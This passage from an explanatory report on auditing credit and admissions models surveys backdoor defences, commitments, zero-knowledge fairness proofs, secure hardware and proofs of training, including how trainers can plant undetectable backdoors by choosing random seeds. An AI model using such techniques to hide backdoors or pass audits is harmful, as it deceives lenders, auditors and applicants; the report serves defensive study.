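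Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence and leave open whether mitigation would also be possible for broader kinds of relationship that are common in real data. Their work proves that hidden influence can in principle be removed without being detected, but it doesn't yet give lenders a tool they could rely on.

### Checking each application as it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who tries to recognise the trigger when somebody uses it. They define success through a game:

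1. The attacker chooses a population of applicants and an honest model.
2. Chance picks one applicant from that population as the trigger.
3. The attacker makes a second model that gives the trigger a different decision but agrees with the honest model on all but a tiny share ε of the population.
4. The defender receives either the honest model with a random applicant, or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

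The defender can read the whole suspect model. One strategy is to train many substitute models, each on a small random set of applications labelled by the suspect model. Most of these sets contain no altered decisions, so most of the substitutes behave like an unmanipulated model. If most substitutes reach a different decision from the suspect model on the current applicant, the defender flags the decision.

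How well this can work depends on the model type's VC dimension, which is the largest number of applications on which models of that type can produce every possible pattern of decisions. This number is 31 for a linear classifier with 30 fields. If the backdoor alters one decision in 100,000, the proof implies that a defender with unlimited computing power would wrongly flag at most about 0.3% of honest applications. An underwriter at the example lender would then have at most about 300 wrongly flagged files to review each year.

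A much faster check for a decision tree is to count the yes/no tests it applies to an applicant before reaching a decision. If applicants are spread evenly, only about one in a million reaches a particular decision that takes 20 tests, so an unusually long path is suspicious. Christiano and colleagues prove that this check works for a single tree of moderate size. They expect similar checks to work for related models, which might include the large collections of trees that many lenders use.

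They also prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can win the game if the model can be any program of reasonable size, even if the defender has the model's full code.

The two approaches suit different threats. In Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker controls the population but not the trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues assume an honest population and let the attacker choose the applicant. Their assumptions fit the sale of approvals better, because a corrupt vendor decides what its customers write on their applications. But Christiano and colleagues' approach disrupts a lender's business less, because it checks each application and leaves the model's ordinary decisions unchanged.

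### Adding noise and training further

A lender can add small random changes to an application several times and average the resulting scores. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that this neutralises any backdoor triggered by a change much smaller than the added noise, however the trainer built the model. For example, random changes of a few hundred dollars to the requested amount would mask a signal in its last digits. But more noise makes the scores less accurate, and a trainer who knows how much the lender adds can design the backdoor to need a larger change. The lender has to catch larger changes in other ways, such as checking the stated income against payslips.

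Noise is also weak protection against a trainer who wants to favour or harm a particular person. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that the trainer can corrupt the answers for every application close to that person's without noticeably reducing the model's overall accuracy. Averaging the model's answers over those applications then returns the corrupted answer. Their own method avoids this because its queries come from the whole population.

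Further training on trusted data can fail to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a trainer can convert any neural network, including a backdoored one, into one that gives the same answers but doesn't change at all under standard further training. They left open how well a backdoor can resist further training if it is undetectable even to someone with the weights.

Ordinary backdoors are less durable, but the evidence is uneven. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences and reports about 3,000 new experiments on image classifiers. NAD, a defence that trains the finished model further, worked well on handwritten digits. On a harder dataset with 100 kinds of object, the backdoor still worked about a quarter of the time after NAD, and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds, NAD badly damaged the model's accuracy. Only one of the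 tested defences succeeded on ImageNet, and it cleans the data before training, which the buyer of a finished model can't do.

Only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows about the defence. Most didn't discuss what the defence does to a clean model, although a lender would mostly be applying it to clean ones. The researchers could measure whether a defence worked because they had planted the backdoors themselves. A lender that trains a vendor's model further can't measure this, so it won't know whether it removed anything.

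### Standardising the application

The published examples of bought approvals hide the signal in details the decision doesn't need. One uses the last digits of the requested loan amount. Another, about a tax office, uses different ways of writing the same address, such as "133 East 64th Street" and "133 E 64th St." A lender can remove such details before they reach the model by rounding amounts, converting addresses to a standard form and replacing free text with fixed choices.

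Standardising amounts between $1,000 and $50,000 to multiples of $500 reduces the possible values from about 4.9 million, counted to the cent, to 99. If applicants control four fields and each has 20 possible values after standardisation, any one application has 160,000 possible versions. The lender can run the model on all of them and check whether some harmless-looking combination turns a clear refusal into an approval.

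Standardising applications only works if the lender's own software does it, since a vendor's software could pass the signal on. It also doesn't stop a signal made of meaningful values, such as a particular combination of employer and loan purpose, if the lender leaves so many fields open that it can't test every version. Nor does it protect someone the model identifies by a credit history that can't be altered. But it is cheap, reduces accuracy only slightly and always treats the same application the same way, so it is probably the best first step for most lenders.

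### Using several vendors, or training in-house

A lender could buy models from three unconnected vendors and use the median score. Suppose two honest models estimate an applicant's chance of default at 11% and 12%, and a corrupt one gives 0%. The average is 7.7%, which would get the loan approved under an 8% cut-off. The median is 11%, so the lender refuses. The corrupt vendor can't get an applicant approved if both other models put the risk above the cut-off, but it can still decide cases where their estimates fall on opposite sides of it. If that happens for 5% of applicants, it affects 5,000 cases a year at the example lender.

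This protection weakens if the vendors aren't independent, for example because they bought the same data or adapted the same foundation model. Even independently trained models can share weaknesses. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, proved that when an attacker has roughly the square of the defender's computing power, every learnable classification task has either a defence against adversarial examples or an attack that fools all defenders of that kind. Their result doesn't establish which is true of lending.

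Training in-house removes the vendor's control over the weights, the code and the random choices made during training, and is often affordable for a small model based on a loan file. A lender that uses a vendor's training data can still import a backdoor with it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such a backdoor is weaker in that a defender can reconstruct the hidden rule if it enters the model only through the outcomes recorded in the training data. The model has to learn such a rule from examples, and a defender who has the model and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can learn it too. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, both the attack and the recovery succeeded with a rule that was easy to learn and failed with one that was hard to learn.

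Kaneko's result doesn't help the lender find or remove the backdoor until the lender has those examples. If a broker confessed and handed over enough bought applications, the lender could reconstruct the rule and search its past approvals for others.

### Random scores and reasons for refusal

Methods that use random queries or noise can give the same application different scores on different days. Suppose a cleaned estimate of default risk has a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and the cut-off is 8%. An applicant whose risk is 8.5% has about a 16% chance of approval on each attempt, and about a 40% chance of being approved at least once in three. People who reapply would therefore be more likely to get a loan than equally risky people who apply once.

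More queries reduce this variation. The lender can also use a secret key to fix the random choices for each applicant, and keep a record of them. A repeated application then gets the same score, and an auditor can reproduce it. The vendor must not know the key, because it could then predict the queries and prepare answers to them. A global mitigator avoids the problem because it produces one fixed model for everybody.

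A lender that must give reasons for a refusal faces another difficulty, because a locally cleaned score is calculated from hundreds of answers about invented applicants. The lender could change one field of the application at a time, clean the score again and report which fields changed it most. But if the score is linear, 31 sufficiently precise cleaned scores are enough to work out the weights of all 30 fields, which would give the lender a scorecard it could read, explain and use directly.

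### Influence on a whole group

Random queries remove a backdoor because it rarely affects the model's answers, but they reproduce a bias against a whole group because that bias is part of the model's typical behaviour. Suppose the vendor's model takes 20 points off the score of everyone in group B, and the applicant in the earlier example and both random applicants belong to that group. The model then gives the random applicants 440 and 500 instead of 460 and 520, and the lender calculates the original applicant's score as 320 instead of 340. The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply here, because the model is wrong about far more than 1% of applicants. A lender that sees only whether borrowers repay might not notice the bias.

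Adding noise and standardising applications don't remove a tilt either. Taking the median of several vendors' scores limits how much any one vendor can affect a group, but it doesn't limit a tilt that they all learned from similar data. The method for shallow trees can correct a tilt because it recalculates the weights from the lender's own records, and in-house training on those records can do the same. Both depend on the records being a fair sample. If the lender has refused most of group B for years, it may have too few repayment records from that group to learn from.

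## Can a lender or college prove that the audited model is the one it uses?

An auditor who has tested or inspected a model still has to establish that the lender uses that model on real applicants. Canaries and old decision letters can expose a substitution, but only where the auditor already knows the true answer. Cryptography allows a stronger check, in which the lender commits to its model before the audit using a short value computed from it, and afterwards shows that its decisions came from that model.

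### Fixing the model before the audit

This short value is a commitment, like the one that fixes the company's answers in an oblivious audit. A lender could make and use one like this:

1. It puts everything that determines a decision into one file: the model's weights, the program that prepares the application, the cut-off, and any rule that overrides the score.
2. It adds a long random number to the file and applies a hash function, a standard procedure that turns a file of any size into a value of fixed length.
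3. It publishes the value or lodges it with a regulator, who records the date.
4. The auditor examines the model and confirms that it matches the value.
5. For later decisions, the lender has to show that the file behind the value produced them.

Coin Center's *How can Cryptographic Proofs Provide a Guarantee of Financial Solvency?* compares a commitment to a sealed envelope, although the commitment is typically only 32 characters long, whatever it contains.

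A commitment is binding, which means that the lender can't find a second file that gives the same value. With a good 256-bit hash function, finding any two matching files would take about 2¹²⁸ (3 × 10³⁸) attempts, so a lender that changes even one weight ends up with a different value. The random number also makes the commitment hiding, which means that the value reveals nothing about the model. Suppose a rival knows all but two of the 50 point values in a lender's scorecard, and each of those two is a whole number from 0 to 100. Without the random number, the rival could compute the commitment for all 10,201 possible scorecards and see which one matches the lender's.

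If the auditor can see the model, step 5 needs no further cryptography. The lender hands over the file and the random number, and the auditor recomputes the value. The auditor then runs the file on past applications and compares the results with what the applicants were told.

*Accountable algorithms* (2017), a law review article by Kroll, Huey and colleagues, applies commitments to automated decisions such as approving loans, granting visas and selecting taxpayers for audit. Publishing the rules for such decisions can disclose private information or help tax cheats avoid an audit. An authority that commits to its rules can keep them secret and still show later that it applied the ones it had fixed in advance. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, the abstract of a talk on this approach, describes logs of automated decisions whose integrity anyone can check. If a lender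 had to commit to each log entry on the day of the decision, it could still enter a false decision that day, but it couldn't change old refusals into approvals when an audit approached.

### Proving a single loan decision

A lender that won't show its model to applicants can use a zero-knowledge proof. Suppose the lender uses the earlier scoring formula (300, plus 4 points per $1,000 of income, minus 10 per $1,000 of debt) and refuses anyone who scores below 350. It would refuse an applicant with an income of $40,000 and debts of $12,000, who scores 340.

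The applicant knows their income and debts, the refusal, and the published commitment. The lender keeps the 300, the 4, the 10, the cut-off and the score secret. It proves that the secret numbers inside the commitment, applied to the applicant's income and debts, give a score below the secret cut-off.

Some commitment schemes allow arithmetic on sealed numbers, much as the company in an oblivious audit can calculate with encrypted ones. If the lender has committed to each number separately, the applicant can multiply the sealed 4 by 40 and the sealed 10 by 12, then add the first result to the sealed 300 and subtract the second. This gives the applicant a sealed score that the lender had no chance to alter. The lender then proves that the sealed score is below the sealed cut-off, without revealing that it is 340. If the lender revealed scores, three applicants who compared theirs could usually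 work out the whole formula.

A zero-knowledge proof must let an honest lender always convince the applicant of a true statement, give a dishonest lender only a negligible chance of proving a false one, and reveal nothing to the applicant except that the statement is true. Everyone must also check proofs against the same published commitment, because a lender that could give each applicant a different commitment could also use a different model for each.

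For a neural network, the lender translates the whole calculation into basic arithmetic and proves that it carried out every step correctly. Producing the proof takes much longer than running the model, but Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* that checking a proof usually takes much less computation than producing one.

The times below come from two papers on proving fairness, *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) and *FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025). The last column scales them to the example lender's 100,000 applications a year.

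| Model | Reported proving time | Time for 100,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 38 inputs | 5.4 seconds for 45,222 decisions | 12 seconds |
| Three-layer neural network, 38 inputs | 40 seconds for 45,222 decisions | 1.5 minutes |
| Image network, 62,000 parameters | 5.9 seconds for one decision | 7 days |
| Image network, 42.5 million parameters | 535 seconds for one decision | 1.7 years |
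| Language model, 13 billion parameters | 15 minutes for one output | 2.9 years |

The rows come from different programs and computers, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The first two rows, which are the most relevant to a loan file, suggest that proving time need not prevent a lender with a small model from using these proofs. The type of model is a bigger obstacle, because Peng and colleagues found that nearly all the research concerns deep neural networks rather than the collections of decision trees common in lending.

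A lender can also check its vendor's model. A vendor that hosts its own model could commit to it before the trial period and attach to each later answer a proof that the same model produced it. The lender would then notice if the vendor replaced the model.

### Three systems that prove fairness

A lender can prove that the committed model made a decision even if that model is unfair. Three research systems add a statement about fairness. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each applicant a personal certificate, OATH covers all the decisions a lender has made, and FairZK calculates a fairness score from the model's weights.

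| | FairProof | OATH | FairZK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement proved | Changing this applicant's sensitive fields wouldn't change the decision, even if other fields also changed by up to a stated distance | The gap in approval rates is below a limit, and the committed model made nearly all the decisions | The committed model has a stated fairness score |
| Data it relies on | The applicant's own data | The lender's calibration data, then real applications | Averages and ranges for each group |
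| Largest model | About 130 parameters | 42.5 million parameters (estimated, not run) | 47 million parameters |
| Proving time | 1.2 to 4.9 minutes per applicant | About 83 minutes per audit for logistic regression | 343 seconds for the largest model |

### FairProof

FairProof works with neural networks that behave like a linear formula within each of many small regions of possible applications. The lender's software starts in the applicant's region and searches outwards for the nearest point where the decision changes. It repeats the search for each value of the sensitive field, such as male and female, and takes the shortest distance. To save time, it reports a figure that may be smaller than this distance but is never larger.

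In one test on German credit data, the proof was 43.5 kilobytes. Checking a proof takes seconds, but producing certificates for 100,000 applicants would take 81 to 340 days of computing, even though the networks tested had only two hidden layers with at most eight units each.

If a model has no field for race or sex, the certificate has no sensitive field to vary. The distance then shows only how far the applicant is from a different decision, and a model that disadvantages a group through postcodes could still give most people good certificates. The evidence that the certificates detect unfairness is also weak. Yadav and colleagues found larger distances for "fair" models than for "unfair" ones, but the "unfair" models were those trained without a standard safeguard against overfitting, which earlier research had linked to unfairness. The safeguard tends to make a model smoother, which could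 increase the distances without reducing discrimination.

### OATH

OATH has three phases. In the first, the lender commits to its model and to calibration data, and proves that the gap in approval rates on those data is below an agreed limit. In the second, each loan applicant receives a signed decision and sends the auditor a commitment to the application and its outcome, which takes about a quarter of a second and reveals nothing to the auditor.

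In the third phase, the audit, the lender proves that the gap across all its recorded decisions is below the limit. The auditor then picks n records at random from each group. For each record, the lender has to prove that the committed model produced the decision and that the record matches the applicant's commitment.

To change the measured gap by ε, a lender must falsify at least a share ε/2 of the records in one of the groups. The auditor therefore catches it with a probability of at least

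1 − (1 − ε/2)ⁿ

With the 3,800 checks per group that Franzese and colleagues use, a lender that hid one percentage point would escape detection about five times in a billion, and one that hid a quarter of a point would escape at most 0.9% of the time. The example lender has to hide three points to conceal its tilt, and 200 checks per group would catch that 95% of the time. Canaries did much worse because the auditor had few of them, whereas here every record can serve as a canary.

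This check can also reveal decisions that bypassed the model. Suppose an employee approved 50 friends in group A by hand and recorded the approvals as the model's. An auditor who checked 3,800 of the group's 80,000 applicants would have a 91% chance of picking at least one of the 50. The checks would not detect these approvals if they came from a backdoor inside the model.

OATH assumes that applicants' data are true, that nobody invents applicants, and that the lender, the auditor and the applicants don't collude. If the lender supplies the app that applicants use to send their commitments, the app might send false ones, which could endanger the whole arrangement. OATH also requires each applicant's group, which a lender may only be able to estimate.

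Its first phase also raises a legal problem, because it reduces the gap by giving each group its own cut-off. A US lender probably couldn't set different cut-offs by race or sex under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender whose model already met the limit wouldn't need them.

### FairZK

FairZK needs no individual applications. For logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues calculate the fairness score from two sums over the model's inputs:

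- A = the sum of each weight × the difference between the two groups' averages
- B = the sum of each weight's size, ignoring its sign, × the largest distance of any applicant from their group's average

score = ¼ × |A| + ½ × B

The difference between the groups' average model outputs can't exceed this score. Suppose a model has a weight of 0.04 for each $1,000 of income and −0.1 for each $1,000 of debt. One group earns $5,000 more on average than the other and owes $1,000 less, so A is 0.04 × 5 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.3. If incomes stay within $50,000 of the group average and debts within $20,000, B is 0.04 × 50 + 0.1 × 20, or 4. The score is then 0.075 + 2, or 2.075. This bound is uninformative because the outputs are probabilities, so their averages can't differ by more than 1 anyway.

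The same thing happened in the experiments. All 18 models that Zhang and colleagues tested had scores above 1, ranging from 1.17 to about 2,022, while their measured gaps were between 0 and 25 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest comparing a model's score with those of public models of the same design. Within each dataset and type of model, fairer models had lower scores, but a small difference in score could accompany a large difference in gap. For example, two neural networks trained on the same income data scored 57.0 and 54.8, although their gaps were 9.5 and 0.7 percentage points.

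Average outputs can also differ much less between groups than approval rates do. If everyone in group A has a 7.9% estimated risk and everyone in group B has 8.1%, the averages differ by only 0.2 percentage points, but a lender with an 8% cut-off approves all of group A and none of group B. Two models that make identical decisions can also have different fairness scores, so a dishonest lender could deliver the one with the better score.

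FairZK took only 343 seconds on a laptop to produce a proof for a model with 47 million parameters. Checking the proof took 16 seconds, but the proof was larger than a gigabyte. The group averages it uses can come from a census, but loan applicants may differ considerably from the general population.

### Who chooses the data

If a provider knows the audit data in advance, it can obtain a valid proof that is badly misleading. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, showed that such a provider could certify a model as over 99% accurate even though it was right in fewer than 30% of new cases from the same population. They also showed that a model could have almost no fairness gap on the audit data and a gap of nearly 100 points elsewhere.

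Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes, not including FairZK, and judged six to be at least partly vulnerable. They judged FairProof and OATH to be resilient, and both keep checking real applications after the model goes into use.

The remedy is for the provider to commit to its model before anyone draws the audit data. The auditor also needs new data for each audit, unless it can keep the old data hidden from the provider.

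In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) propose a way for a bank examiner to draw such a sample. The bank commits to its full file of applications, and random numbers from a public source then determine which ones to test. The dates of the draws are fixed in advance, so the examiner can't wait for a number that suits the bank.

They tested part of this design on US mortgage applications from 2022, using logistic regression with four inputs. For a sample of 32,768 applications, the software needed 32 proofs, each taking less than four seconds. The resulting gap was within 0.3 percentage points of the true one.

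The prototype left out several safeguards. It used a fixed number instead of a fresh random one, and it had no commitment to the full file, so a bank could have removed awkward applications beforehand. It also had no separate commitment to the model, so only the key that the examiner used to check the proofs tied them to a particular model. The underlying software couldn't handle gradient-boosted trees, a common type of model that combines many decision trees.

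FairProof, OATH, FairZK and ZK-SR117 are research prototypes, and none of the four papers reports that a lender or college uses its system for live decisions.

### Secure hardware

A lender can also run its model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that other software on the machine isn't supposed to read or alter. Intel, Amazon and Microsoft offer versions. The hardware signs a statement that identifies the program by its hash, and the auditor compares that hash with the one filed before the audit. The statement must also cover the model file, or the lender could load a different model into the approved program.

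Running the model in secure hardware is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, because the model runs at nearly its normal speed. It also works for any kind of model, including collections of decision trees. But the auditor has to trust the manufacturer, its supply chain and the service that confirms the signatures. Uddin and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in such hardware, including the Foreshadow and Plundervolt attacks on Intel's version. If the lender owns the machine, the party with a motive to cheat also has physical access to it. Renting the hardware from a cloud company reduces that risk, but the auditor must then trust the cloud company too.

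A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematical assumptions instead of a hardware manufacturer. It is probably the better choice for a scorecard or logistic regression, where proofs take seconds. A lender that uses a large collection of decision trees would find secure hardware more practical for now. As a further check, the lender could give the auditor a random sample of decisions to recompute.

### A committed model can contain a backdoor

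Suppose the bank that hired Snoogle commits to the finished model and proves that each decision came from it. A customer who has paid Snoogle still gets an approval with a valid proof, because the committed model does approve that application. Secure hardware would confirm the approval in the same way. Both methods establish which model made the decision, and some versions also establish a property of the model, such as a small gap between groups, but a trainer can build a backdoor into a model that passes all of these checks.

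FairProof's certificates are a partial exception. A refused applicant's certificate gives a distance, and no change to the application smaller than that distance would have produced an approval. This rules out a trigger within that distance for that applicant, but not one that needs a larger change. The search may also become impractical for networks much bigger than the tiny ones tested.

Commitments do help with backdoors in two other ways. A vendor can't add one after the commitment without changing the value. If a broker later confesses, an auditor can test the exact model that made the suspicious decisions, as long as the lender has kept the file and the random number. To find out whether the trainer built in a backdoor from the start, the auditor needs evidence about the training.

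### Inputs, exceptions and updates

A proof covers only the calculation, so a lender that enters an income of $30,000 for someone who earns $40,000 can still produce a valid proof of the resulting refusal. Applicants can catch this only if they see every input, including the credit file the lender obtained and any figures it derived from that file. A credit bureau could sign the files it sends, and the lender could prove that it used the signed version. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that such arrangements can establish where data came from, but not that the source was right.

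The model does not make every decision. A branch employee may discourage a person from applying, or an underwriter may overrule the score. The lender should record each override with a reason and commit to the record at once. If applicants know that every automated decision comes with a proof, a missing proof gives them a reason to complain. People who never managed to apply have no decision to check, so the auditor has to look for such cases in other ways, such as by submitting undeclared test applications.

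Frequent updates create more work, because each new version of a model needs its own commitment and audit. If the example lender replaced its model every month, each version would decide about 8,300 applications. With only those applications, an auditor could measure the approval gap to within about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for a full year. For more precision, the auditor could test each version on a larger pool of applications drawn after the lender had committed to that version.

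The lender could also lodge 20 versions and decide later which one to present as the model in use. To prevent this, each decision letter should include the commitment for the version used. Colleges have an easier task because they can commit to one model before the application deadline and keep it for the whole admissions cycle.

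## Can a trainer prove that the model was trained as agreed?

Training is a calculation, so another party can in principle repeat it, or the trainer can prove that it trained the model correctly. Both methods check whether the agreed procedure produced the finished model, not whether the model contains a backdoor. They matter most for backdoors that no analysis of the weights can find.

### What the parties have to fix

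A check on training needs a fixed record of everything that affects the result:

- the data, including the outcome for each past applicant
- the code, including the program that cleans the data
- the settings, such as how many passes to make over the data
- the order in which the procedure uses the records
- the random numbers.

Before training begins, the trainer can commit to the data, code and settings, and also to the starting model when adapting an existing one. Random numbers usually determine the order of the records, because most training procedures for neural networks shuffle the data before each pass. Random numbers also set the starting weights.

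Goldwasser and colleagues proved that control over the random numbers used in training is enough to plant a backdoor. In their constructions for networks that an auditor can inspect in full, the trainer runs the agreed code on the agreed data and tampers only with these numbers. Even if the trainer hands them over afterwards, no feasible test can distinguish them from properly generated ones. An auditor who repeated the training with them would get exactly the delivered model, including the backdoor.

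A trainer has less freedom if it must use a public standard method to derive all its random numbers from one short number, called a seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so the trainer can choose only the seed. It could still try many seeds and keep the one that produced the model it liked best. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 demonstration that a trainer can bias a model by choosing the random numbers and still pass a proof of training.

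### The Hot Lotto fraud

An insider can rig a random number generator, as a fraud against American state lotteries shows. Eddie Tipton was a security director at the Multi-State Lottery Association, which built the computers that drew the winning numbers in Wisconsin and sold others elsewhere. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016) describes an altered file in the Wisconsin machines that made the numbers predictable on three days of the year, if the drawing fell on a Wednesday or Saturday and took place after 8 p.m. On 29 December 2007, a former business partner won a $2 million jackpot there with numbers Tipton had supplied, and the lottery paid out $783,257 after tax. The scheme was discovered only after people tried to claim a later jackpot, in a game called Hot Lotto, without saying who owned the ticket. Tipton confessed in 2017 and received a 25-year sentence.

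Only four of the 314 Wisconsin drawings between December 2007 and December 2010 met the conditions. The numbers drawn on those days looked like any others, so statistical tests of the machines' output would almost certainly have found nothing.

The association normally sent its code to an outside body for verification, but investigators found a different file in the machines. According to the former partner, Tipton said that the altered file had the same size and checksum as the legitimate one. A simple checksum catches accidental copying errors but not deliberate substitution, so a commitment needs a cryptographic hash. The investigators could settle the matter because the lottery had kept the old machines in locked storage. When an analyst recreated the conditions of the four drawings, the machines produced the same winning numbers.

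The random seed used to train a credit model can be public, as long as the trainer doesn't choose it and nobody knows it until the trainer has committed to the data, code and settings. A trainer who learned the seed earlier could keep adjusting the settings until they produced the result it wanted.

### Three sources of honest random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues name three remedies. In the simplest, the party that verifies the training supplies the random numbers. A lender can send its vendor a seed after the vendor has committed to everything else, which costs nothing. A regulator that suspects both the lender and the vendor should supply its own seed.

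The second remedy is for the trainer to prove that it drew the random numbers honestly. In *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to its random draws and proves facts about them in zero knowledge. If the protocol also uses a trusted public source of random numbers, anyone can inspect the record afterwards, though the prototype doesn't yet offer this. For a logistic regression on data the size of a standard set of handwritten digits, verification took three hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for an earlier method. The prototype proves that the model protects the privacy of people in the training data, not that it has no backdoor. But it suggests that proving random draws honest is practical for a trainer of a small model.

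The third remedy is for several parties to generate the numbers together. Suppose the lender, the vendor and an auditor each pick a number from 0 to 99 and commit to it. They then reveal 37, 45 and 81, add them up to get 163, and keep the last two digits, 63. If even one of them picked at random, every result was equally likely, whatever the other two did. The last party to reveal its number can work out the result first and might refuse to reveal it if it dislikes the result. The others should treat a refusal as a failed check, since starting over would give that party another try. The same procedure works for a real seed, which would be much longer.

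### Training the model again

The least demanding check is to repeat the training from the trainer's records and compare the results. For the kinds of model most common in lending, this takes very little computing time. In experiments by Melissaris and colleagues, the standard software took about 0.2 seconds to build a model of 100 decision trees from the records of 30,001 credit card clients.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, designed a version for larger models that can also settle disputes:

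1. The trainer saves the weights at regular checkpoints and commits to all of them with a single value.
2. The auditor receives the data, settings and random numbers, repeats the training and computes the same value.
3. If the two values differ, the parties compare their halfway points, then the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on.

With 1,024 checkpoints, ten comparisons are enough to find the first stretch of training on which the trainer and its accuser disagree. A judge can then repeat only that stretch to see who is right, which also protects an honest trainer from a false accusation.

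Results can differ even when the trainer is honest, because computers round numbers and the order of a sum affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Different graphics chips, the processors that train most neural networks, add numbers in different orders. Srivastava and colleagues trained on three types of chip with the same software, seed and data order, and still got different models. Such models can be about equally accurate overall but disagree on many individual cases.

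An auditor who accepts an approximate match gives a dishonest trainer room to hide changes, and researchers have forged the evidence in earlier schemes that worked this way. Srivastava and colleagues instead have both sides calculate with extra digits and round after each operation. When a number is so close to a rounding boundary that two chips might round it differently, the trainer records which way it was rounded, and the auditor rounds it the same way. This gave identical results on all three chips for an image network with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. *Hawkeye* (2026) addresses the related case of an auditor who wants to repeat a graphics chip's calculation on an ordinary processor.

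For large models, the auditor also needs nearly as much computing power as the trainer to repeat the training. Repeating only part of it takes less computing power but is a much weaker check. If the trainer departed from the procedure in one of 1,000 stretches of training, an auditor who repeated 50 stretches at random would have a 5% chance of including that one.

Confidentiality can be a bigger obstacle for a lender's model, because the vendor's training data may describe other lenders' customers. A regulator may be able to demand the data, or an auditor can retrain the model in a secure room. If the vendor won't show anybody the data, it needs a proof of training.

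### A proof for boosted trees

Gradient-boosted trees are among the most effective models for tables of data such as loan files. Training builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. Melissaris and colleagues, some of whom work at JPMorgan, built the first zero-knowledge proof of training for XGBoost, the best-known software for building these models.

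The trainer commits to the data, the finished trees and the starting score that every applicant gets before the first tree. It then proves that the stated procedure produces exactly those trees from those data. Repeating the whole training inside a proof would be very slow, so the proof starts from the finished trees. It follows each past borrower down each tree, recalculates the totals at every branching point, and checks that the split there is the best available.

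XGBoost measures a split by its gain:

gain = ½ × [G₁² ÷ (H₁ + λ) + G₂² ÷ (H₂ + λ) − G² ÷ (H + λ)] − γ

For each borrower, p is the current estimate of the chance of default, and y is the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. G is the sum of p − y over all borrowers at the branching point, and H is the sum of p(1 − p) over the same borrowers. The subscripts 1 and 2 mark the same sums for the two branches, and λ and γ are settings that discourage needlessly detailed trees.

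Suppose 100 borrowers reach a branching point, 20 of them defaulted, and the model so far gives each a 20% chance of default. Splitting them by income puts 16 of the defaulters in a branch of 40 people, so G₁ = 40 × 0.2 − 16 = −8 and H₁ = 40 × 0.16 = 6.4. With λ = 1 and γ = 0, the gain is about 7.3. Splitting them by postcode puts 12 defaulters in a branch of 50, for a gain of only 0.4. A trainer that wanted the model to use postcode here couldn't produce a valid proof, because the proof compares the chosen split with every alternative. With 23 fields divided into 128 bands each, there are nearly 3,000 alternatives.

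Melissaris and colleagues timed the proof on three datasets, using 100 trees with five levels of branching. The proof took less time on a fast local network than on a slower connection.

| Data | Records | Proving time | Data exchanged | Accuracy, ZKBoost | Accuracy, standard XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 19–32 minutes | 52 GB | 97.1% | 98.0% |
| Credit card default | 30,001 | 22–38 minutes | 61 GB | 81.9% | 81.7% |
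| Forest cover | 50,000 | 53–93 minutes | 154 GB | 86.4% | 86.1% |

Even the fastest credit card proof took about 6,000 times as long as ordinary training, but a lender that replaces its model once or twice a year could wait half an hour. Proof time grows in proportion to the number of trees and much more slowly with the number of records, so a larger loan file should be manageable.

This version of XGBoost makes no random choices, so the trainer has no seed to manipulate. Many practitioners train each tree on a random part of the data, and a proof for that method would need one of the three remedies. ZKBoost also handles only yes/no outcomes, and it simplifies how XGBoost divides fields into bands and treats missing values. The trainer must use the modified software from the start, so it can't prove how it trained a model it already has. The auditor must take part while the proof runs, so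 each new auditor needs a new run.

The accuracy figures measure only yes/no predictions. A lender with a cut-off at 8% risk also needs accurate risk estimates, and ZKBoost uses a straight line instead of the usual curve to convert scores into probabilities. The lender should check how this affects its estimates before relying on them.

### Neural networks and language models

Proofs for neural networks require much more computation, because training repeats a long calculation many thousands of times. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, estimate that proving every training step for VGG-11, an image network, over 150 passes through its data would take 118,671 hours, or about 13.5 years.

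They propose to certify a property of the finished model instead. Their measure, directional sharpness, is how far a series of small changes to the weights can raise the model's error on its training data. In their experiments, it flagged overfitted models and models with backdoors even when accuracy tests did not, but it can't reveal undetectable backdoors.

Lenders that use a language model usually adapt an existing one, which takes far less training than building a new one. A common method keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) and *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describe ways to prove the steps of this kind of adaptation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof of the finished model's performance instead of its training. The trainer commits to the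 model, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the trainer proves how well the model scores on them.

| Work | What the proof covers | Reported size or cost | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
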